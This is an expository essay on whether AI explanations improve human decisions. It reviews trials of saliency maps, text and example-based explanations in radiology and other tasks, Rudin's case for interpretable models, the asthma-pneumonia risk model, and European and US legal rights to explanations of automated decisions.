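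Reviews have not settled whether explanations improve decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 medical studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations. These reviews combine many formats and tasks, so individual trials tell us more about when explanations help.

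### Text and saliency maps for the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text explanations and saliency maps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a text explanation, and advice with both. The text came from a model trained on MIMIC-NLE, the dataset of explanations from radiology reports.

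The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70 percent of the time. They told participants that each condition used a different model, although all four used the same classifier. Nobody worked without advice, so the trial can measure what the explanations added but not whether the model helped.

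Three radiologists determined whether the advice was right and rated, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was medically correct. The rating measures how accurately an explanation describes the X-ray, not how faithful it is to the classifier.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a map, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone. Participants agreed with the model 67.3 percent of the time when they had only text, compared with an average of 63.8 percent in the other conditions. Most of the advice was right, so the extra agreement often led to correct decisions, and overall accuracy did not show the harm done when the advice was wrong.

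Participants' preferences did not match these results:

| Shown with the advice | Average rank (1 is best) | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 43.1 seconds |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 36.0 seconds |
| Map | 3.11 | 39.6 seconds |

The doctors also estimated that the model was 17 percent less accurate with maps than with text, although it was the same model. If a hospital asked its doctors which format to buy, they would probably choose text alone, even though the doctors in the study were worst at catching errors with it.

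The quality of the explanation also mattered. When the advice was wrong and the explanation was comparatively good, participants given a text explanation were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the model than participants given no explanation. In one such case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. A good explanation can describe something that is really on the X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis.

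When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a map, because people were less likely to reject the advice when the explanation was in words. A map that highlights the wrong area seems to make readers distrust the advice more than a sentence with a wrong detail does. This helps them reject wrong diagnoses, but also leads them to reject some right ones.

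The combination of text and map did best when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When right advice came with a poor explanation or wrong advice with a good one, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and a doctor can't know in advance which kind of case she has.

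Kayser and colleagues registered their study in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. But many of the differences are significant only at the 5 percent level, before correction for the number of comparisons. The trial was also online and did not follow participants over time, so it can't show whether doctors would learn to distrust fluent text.

### When the explanation reveals the bias

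Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

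According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial, accuracy was 4.4 points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without a model. This gain includes the effect of the model's predictions, so it doesn't measure what the explanations contributed. With a biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without a model, and the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

The explanations showed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, just as a saliency map can highlight hospital A's marker. But unlike a developer, a doctor can't alter the X-ray to test the model, and she may not know that classifiers use shortcuts. She may assume the model has found a connection she doesn't know about.

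### Highlighted regions or similar examples

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a chest X-ray trial that compared highlighted regions with example images. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight cases with simulated advice that was right in six and wrong in two. One group saw boxes drawn around the important regions of the X-ray. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a statement that the two were similar according to the model.

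| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the trial may have been too small to detect a difference there. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and were quicker to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may therefore have helped mainly by making physicians accept advice that was usually right. The trial had no condition with advice alone. Radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples, so the trial tested the two formats under favourable conditions, not an actual explanation method.

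Two other studies were more favourable to similar cases. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people check an image classifier's labels and found that saliency maps were no more effective than the nearest training images. In a harder task with dog breeds, people shown the maps did worse than the classifier alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while they made predictions with a model's help. Feature scores did not improve their decisions and increased over-reliance on the model. Similar cases led to better decisions than the scores did.

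How the examples are chosen may explain some of this disagreement. A typical X-ray of the suggested disease always supports the advice, but a search for the most similar patients can also return some with a different diagnosis, which gives the doctor a reason to doubt the advice. Examples can raise trust without a measurable gain in accuracy, as they did for the pathologists who adjusted their own image searches.

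*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with a model's prediction, either alone or with one of several explanations. People who saw feature scores did not estimate significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. The only group that did was shown ranges of values for a house's features at which the prediction would have been different. But the explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so it goes too far to claim that such ranges are clearly superior. When participants later guessed the model's predictions for new houses, none of the explanations had made them significantly better at it.

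### Explanations written by large language models

The text in Kayser and colleagues' trial came from a small specialised model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

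Radiologists with the step-by-step text were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis. The list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. But the formats also changed what GPT-4 advised. Its diagnosis was right in 80 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75 percent with the plain format, while the first item on the list was right in 65 percent. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step text had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison also excludes cases in which the model's help mattered most.

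They conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain format. With the list, they chose the wrong first item 80.0 percent of the time. These figures come from a handful of cases, since a model that is right in 80 percent of 20 cases is wrong in only four.

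The task may matter as much as the format of the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with visual puzzles in which people infer a missing panel from the pattern of the others. They showed 27 people each puzzle, then the model's answer, then an explanation, either an occlusion heatmap or text from a language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after people saw the answer but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8 percent. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

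In a second experiment, with 100 people, the researchers chose puzzles so that the model was right 60 percent of the time. People alone solved 24.6 percent, and the groups that saw the model's answer solved 53.5 to 60.5 percent. Adding text, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option made no significant difference. People with text corrected 16.2 percent of the model's errors and those with probabilities corrected 37.5 percent, but with 20 people per group this difference was not quite significant.

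The researchers then gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The model was again right 60 percent of the time:

| Shown with the answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Text from a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Text from an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
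| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's text improved the results in both columns, which persuasion alone cannot do. It was also the only format with which people did better than the model alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The result needs replication because each group had only 20 people, and because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which may be a misprint.

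A reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line, because everything she needs is in the question. A written explanation of a visual puzzle also states a rule that she could check against the panels, but she first has to translate the words into shapes. A radiologist who reads that a shadow "suggests pneumonia" cannot tell from the sentence and the image alone whether the diagnosis is correct.

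### How long people look at explanations

Explanations can only help people who read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the model's suggestion with or without feature scores, and then made a final prediction. The scores appeared as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

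Participants spent less than five seconds on the second choice in 44.8 percent of cases. For some participants, the researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong option, and 87 percent of these participants missed it. The instruction appeared in an easy case where the model agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, participants took about half as long when the model agreed with them as when it did not.

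This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves some errors undetected. If a doctor and the pneumonia classifier make the same mistake, she will probably not study the explanation that could have alerted her to it.

When the model disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. They were much more likely to do so with text or bar charts than with no explanation. People with no experience of AI who saw text switched to the model's answer in 76.7 percent of cases when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

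The comparison between formats is flawed because the group without explanations and the group with highlights saw scripted suggestions, while the other two groups saw suggestions from a real model in a later round. Spillner and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent for first choices to 72.3 percent for final ones, but participants would have done about as well by always following the model, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73 percent.

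Professionals who read medical data may be more thorough. Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. A model suggested where arousals began, and the professionals saw these suggestions either alone or with DeepLIFT scores, confidence scores and the threshold the model used. For some recordings, they had the suggestions from the start. For others, they first marked the arousals themselves and then used the model to check their work.

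When they used the model as a check, the additional information improved their median performance on individual events by about 30 percent. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. However, they received all the additional information together, so the improvement may be due to the confidence scores rather than the saliency scores.

Another problem is that each condition always used its own recording. The model found 95 percent of the arousals in the recording used with explanations and a later check, but 85 percent in the one used for the matching condition without explanations. Some of the 30 percent may therefore reflect better advice. The standard for a right answer is also uncertain, since the professionals' own markings agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

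### How much could an explanation help at best?

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little to gain. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Let $V$ be the information she has, $a$ her action, $s$ the true state of affairs and $u(a, s)$ the value of the result. Her average result is

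$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big]$$

She knows exactly how often each state occurs with each piece of information $v$, and for each $v$ she takes the action with the best expected result.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy of a healthy patient is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Suppose 40 percent of patients have the disease. Without information about the individual patient, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so doing nothing, at 0.5, is the better choice. If the X-ray revealed every case, the average would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so no explanation of the X-ray could improve her decisions by more than 0.2. For real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimate the maximum improvement at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the result without information.

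There is also a proof that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction. The explanation is computed from these two, so it adds no information about the patient. Explanations can help only because real people don't always use all the information they have. For example, a saliency map may draw a tired doctor's attention to a shadow on the X-ray that she overlooked.

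The proof is less discouraging for similar cases than it seems, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how often such X-rays go with pneumonia and so learns nothing from a past patient. A real doctor doesn't know this and may learn something from a past patient's outcome. In the hospital data, the nearest cases by themselves carried more information about the diagnosis than LIME or SHAP scores, though far less than the patient's full data.

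Before running a trial, researchers can use this approach to measure how much of the available information people use on their own. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements. In the original experiment, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and even explanations written by experts made no difference.

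### Why random highlighting helped

In the other experiment they reanalysed, people had to detect fake hotel reviews. This is hard, and people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Here every format helped:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
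| Words highlighted at random | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, yet they gave most of the 10-point improvement that LIME gave over no explanation. LIME did only 3 points better than random highlighting, and the intervals overlap. Without random highlights as a comparison, the trial's designers could have credited all 10 points to LIME's choice of words.

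The highlights may have made people read more carefully. They may also have made the model look more competent, so that people followed it more often, which improves accuracy whenever the model is better than they are. These effects can't be told apart by accuracy alone, but with a worse model, more careful reading would still help, while greater trust would do harm.

Drug trials use placebos to deal with the same difficulty. A trial of saliency maps could include maps for a different X-ray or from a network with random weights, and a trial of similar cases could include patients drawn at random. If the real explanation does no better than the placebo, any benefit does not come from its content, so making it more faithful would probably not help. None of the X-ray trials described above included a placebo.

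### Does the user have to be able to check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) proposes a reason why explanations fail to help in so many trials. As Guo and colleagues summarize it, an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the model's recommendation. The LSAT results fit this well, since a reader can follow the argument and find the faulty step. Most saliency maps don't allow this check because they only show the doctor where to look.

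Guo and colleagues object that information can improve people's decisions without helping them verify anything. A doctor who learns that the classifier is often wrong about patients like hers can't tell whether it is wrong this time, but she has good reason to rely more on her own examination of the patient. The local accuracy that Olsson and colleagues proposed is this kind of information. The random highlights are a more difficult counterexample, because they improved decisions without giving people anything to check.

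The fake-review experiment therefore counts against the view that explanations help only through verification. But part of that improvement may have come from greater trust in the model, and trust can't help anyone reject wrong advice. It is easier to defend a narrower version of Fok and Weld's claim, that to catch an error a person needs something she can check or some sign that the model is unreliable in this case.

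Even then, being able to check the explanation may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see that the model was responding to bone density, but this did not protect them from its errors. Spillner and colleagues' participants rarely read closely when the model agreed with them. In Kayser and colleagues' trial, medically correct text made people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, so an explanation can pass a check even when the advice is wrong.

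The doctor at hospital A, for example, could confirm from the X-ray that the lower right lung shows consolidation. This would verify the sentence but not the diagnosis, because heart failure can produce a similar cloudy patch.

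## Is an after-the-fact explanation enough for a high-stakes decision?

A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient even if the explanation that came with it described the X-ray correctly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Developers restrict the form of these models, for instance by allowing only a few rules, so that people in the field can understand them. Rudin's main reasons are that explanations of a black box are bound to be wrong some of the time and that an interpretable model is often just as accurate as a black box.

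### Must an explanation sometimes be wrong?

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If this second model matched the black box completely, a hospital could use it instead. As long as the hospital still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90 percent of patients, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

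Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to its scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. The linear model would then predict the scores well and still give a false account of how COMPAS calculates them. (A score that never uses race can still treat one group unfairly, but that is a different accusation.)

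The first premise is less convincing for explanations that don't try to replace the model. Suppose the developer reports that painting over hospital A's marker lowers the pneumonia classifier's output from 0.83 to 0.6. Her statement is entirely true, although nobody could use it to diagnose the next patient.

Rudin argues that an incomplete explanation may give people too little information to be useful. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". An explanation can also leave out what the model ignores. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would not learn it from a list of feature scores, which covers only the factors that the model receives, but a judge who could read the formula would see that the seriousness of the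 crime was missing.

### Are interpretable models as accurate?

CORELS, a program that Rudin describes, learned these rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

- If the defendant is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
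- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program looks for the list of rules that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of these factors, about 73 percent of the questionnaires ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) will contain at least one mistake.

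This comparison supports only part of the premise. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The result is a good argument against secret scores, but it doesn't show how a short list of rules compares with a good complex model. Rudin's work on electrical grid failures in New York City is more relevant. Different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

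Both examples use tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for this kind of data.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. A less accurate system learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia.

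Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

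The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment, and a network could have learned to send them home as well.

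Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible interpretable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. It calculates the probability of death, $p$, from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a coloured chart. A doctor can look up her patient's value on every curve and add up the results. Each extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. With 46 features and ten pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the new model came close to them.

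The curves showed the asthma effect again, and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients got care earlier. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the researchers believe the 1990s network had learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

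A developer can delete the asthma curve or ask a doctor to redraw it. The data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without intensive care, since these patients usually received it. Whether the curve needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under the care they actually get.

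Interpretable models can also become too large to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues built a model with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 curves and charts. Its AUC was 0.783, practically the same as that of the best black box. They then explained three patients' predictions by showing the six largest contributions to each. Such a list looks much like a list of SHAP values, but it contains the numbers the model adds up to make its prediction. Still, a doctor who reads only six curves won't find a dangerous one among the rest.

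### What would post-hoc explanations have shown?

A developer could probably have found the asthma problem in the neural network by using feature scores. For an asthmatic patient, occlusion or SHAP would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. If she saw this in many patients, she could have changed asthma from "yes" to "no" in their records and run the network again. With 46 features, she could have tested each one this way. She might still have missed an effect that occurs only in some combinations of features, such as asthma lowering the predicted risk only in older patients.

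A verbal explanation would have been the least likely to help. An explainer trained on doctors' notes would have attributed a low-risk prediction to the patient's age or normal blood pressure, because doctors don't write that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

A search for similar cases would probably have returned other asthmatic patients who had survived, which would seem to confirm the prediction. But a full hospital record also includes the treatment, which was not among the network's 46 features. A doctor who read that these patients had all gone to intensive care could have worked out why they survived. Neither the feature scores nor the curves of the interpretable model contain this information. The doctor would have missed it if the tool had shown her only the 46 features and the outcome.

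### Testing the model instead of explaining its predictions

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. They would rely on thorough validation of the model, including tests on patients from other hospitals, and use explanations mainly to help developers and auditors examine the model as a whole. In *Science* the same year, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen advised regulators to ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness, from clinical trials where appropriate, instead of requiring explanations. Doctors already use some drugs on this basis, without fully knowing how they work.

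The trials of explanations support this view, since doctors who were given an explanation often failed to notice that the model was wrong. Validation would also catch the pneumonia classifier's reliance on the marker. If the classifier does much worse at hospitals whose scanners print no marker, the developer knows that something is wrong before she sees any explanation.

To find the asthma problem safely, someone had to look at what the model had learned and recognize that it was dangerous. Validation on past patients would not have caught it, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the model's low-risk ratings for asthmatics matched their outcomes. Testing at another hospital would not have helped if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the error, but only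 by sending some asthmatic patients home.

Tests for bias have a similar limitation, because they measure only what somebody has thought of. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer, but whose hiring process accepted only candidates with programming experience. No standard fairness test would have looked for that requirement. A list of the words that counted in a candidate's favour might have revealed it, and the hospital could then have measured how many people it had wrongly turned away.

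### When there is no interpretable model to choose

A radiologist can't replace the pneumonia classifier with four rules, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example with networks that classify an image by comparing it to typical training examples. Madsen and colleagues point out that usually only part of such a network is interpretable. The comparison may be easy to follow, but an ordinary black box still computes the activations being compared.

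Madsen and colleagues also note that most companies lack the expertise to build an interpretable model for text. These companies can choose between a simple model that performs poorly and a pre-trained language model that performs well. In practice, they have to decide whether an imperfect explanation is better than none.

Rudin's own example suggests that an after-the-fact explanation can be enough. The network of Zech and colleagues responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of scanner, and Rudin says that even an "explainable" model would have revealed this. An explanation doesn't have to be right about every patient to expose a fault that affects thousands of them, especially if a developer then confirms the fault by experiment. Finding such a fault is much easier than judging whether a doctor should trust one diagnosis.

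Using a less accurate model can also harm patients. Based on the AUCs from the 1990s, if we pair a patient who died with one who survived, logistic regression gives the survivor the higher risk in 23 of 100 pairs, and the neural network in 14. Logistic regression may therefore have sent home some patients whom the network would have admitted. But predicting low risk for asthmatic patients counted as accurate in the same data, so part of the network's advantage may have come from patterns that would have harmed people. Nobody can tell how large that part was without knowing what the network had learned.

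Madsen and colleagues conclude that neither side has succeeded. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them, while many models that are supposed to be interpretable turn out to be so only in part. They describe three alternatives:

- Developers train the model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful to it.
- They train it on inputs with parts missing, so that anyone can delete a highlighted word and measure whether it mattered.
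- They train it to explain itself, which Madsen and colleagues consider dangerous without solid evidence that its explanations are faithful.

When a model is trained on incomplete inputs, the inputs in deletion tests are no longer unfamiliar to it. But a test that shows a word affected the prediction still can't tell us whether the model was right to use it, so deletion tests would not reveal that the asthma rule is a mistake.

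### What European law requires

Rudin proposed a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model is. She conceded that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. By contrast, the rules below require explanations and leave the choice of model to the company.

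In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it reported a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court said there were clear signs that this information was false. Explanations can be made to look innocent, which is a serious problem when the company explaining a decision is also accountable for it.

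Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step.

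The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the model again. Feature scores are a poor substitute for this test, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee an answer. Rudin warns that even a true statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified", covers only one of several possible changes, and another may be easier for the applicant.

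A text can meet the requirement if the company bases it on such experiments. If a language model merely writes a plausible reason, there is no guarantee that the reason describes the procedure the company used. Similar cases are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they don't explain how the company used the applicant's data, and they may disclose other people's data. The company could probably give the applicant a list as short as the one from CORELS without changing it.

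The applicant still has to find out whether the explanation is true. A court-appointed expert in Austria wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require this. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. So an authority with the expertise can check an explanation that she can't check herself.

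### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by a decision a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions with serious effects that a bank, employer or other organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

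None of the three families of explanation can explain the system's role in the decision. A saliency map, for example, can't show whether the loan officer read the score or simply followed it, so the bank has to describe this itself. Feature scores, or a text based on them, could help explain the main elements of the decision if the bank has checked them against the model.

The Act's list of systems covered by this right includes credit assessment, but most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. The patient at hospital A therefore probably could not use Article 86 to ask why the classifier gave her X-ray 0.83. The GDPR would not help her much either if her doctor made the diagnosis and used the output only as advice.

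The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules, partly because technical standards were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86. In *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a consolidated text of the Act's timetable, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the exceptions do not include the chapter that contains Article 86.

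But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to credit assessment and similar uses from 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk, and it's unclear whether a court would agree. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them is also delayed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Until that duty applies, some people won't know that they have anything to ask about.

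The GDPR right does not depend on these dates. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that these were still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and it's not enough to tell her that her score was too low. The official commentary on the rule states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

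This rule requires a short list of factors, so feature scores fit it best of the three types of explanation. A similar case doesn't identify any factors, and a written reason is acceptable only if it identifies the right ones.

The commentary suggests two methods for choosing the reasons, which differ only in their baseline. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for income and 15 for time in her current job. Applicants who barely passed averaged 30 and 18, so income is her main weakness, with a gap of 10 points against 3. All applicants together averaged 28 and 27, so by the second method her main weakness is time in the job, with a gap of 12 points against 8. The lender may use either method, so two lenders with the same scoring formula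 could lawfully give her different main reasons.

With a scoring formula that adds up points, at least the points are exact. For a neural network, the lender first has to estimate each factor's contribution, and the estimate depends on the method and the baseline. The notice also doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision.
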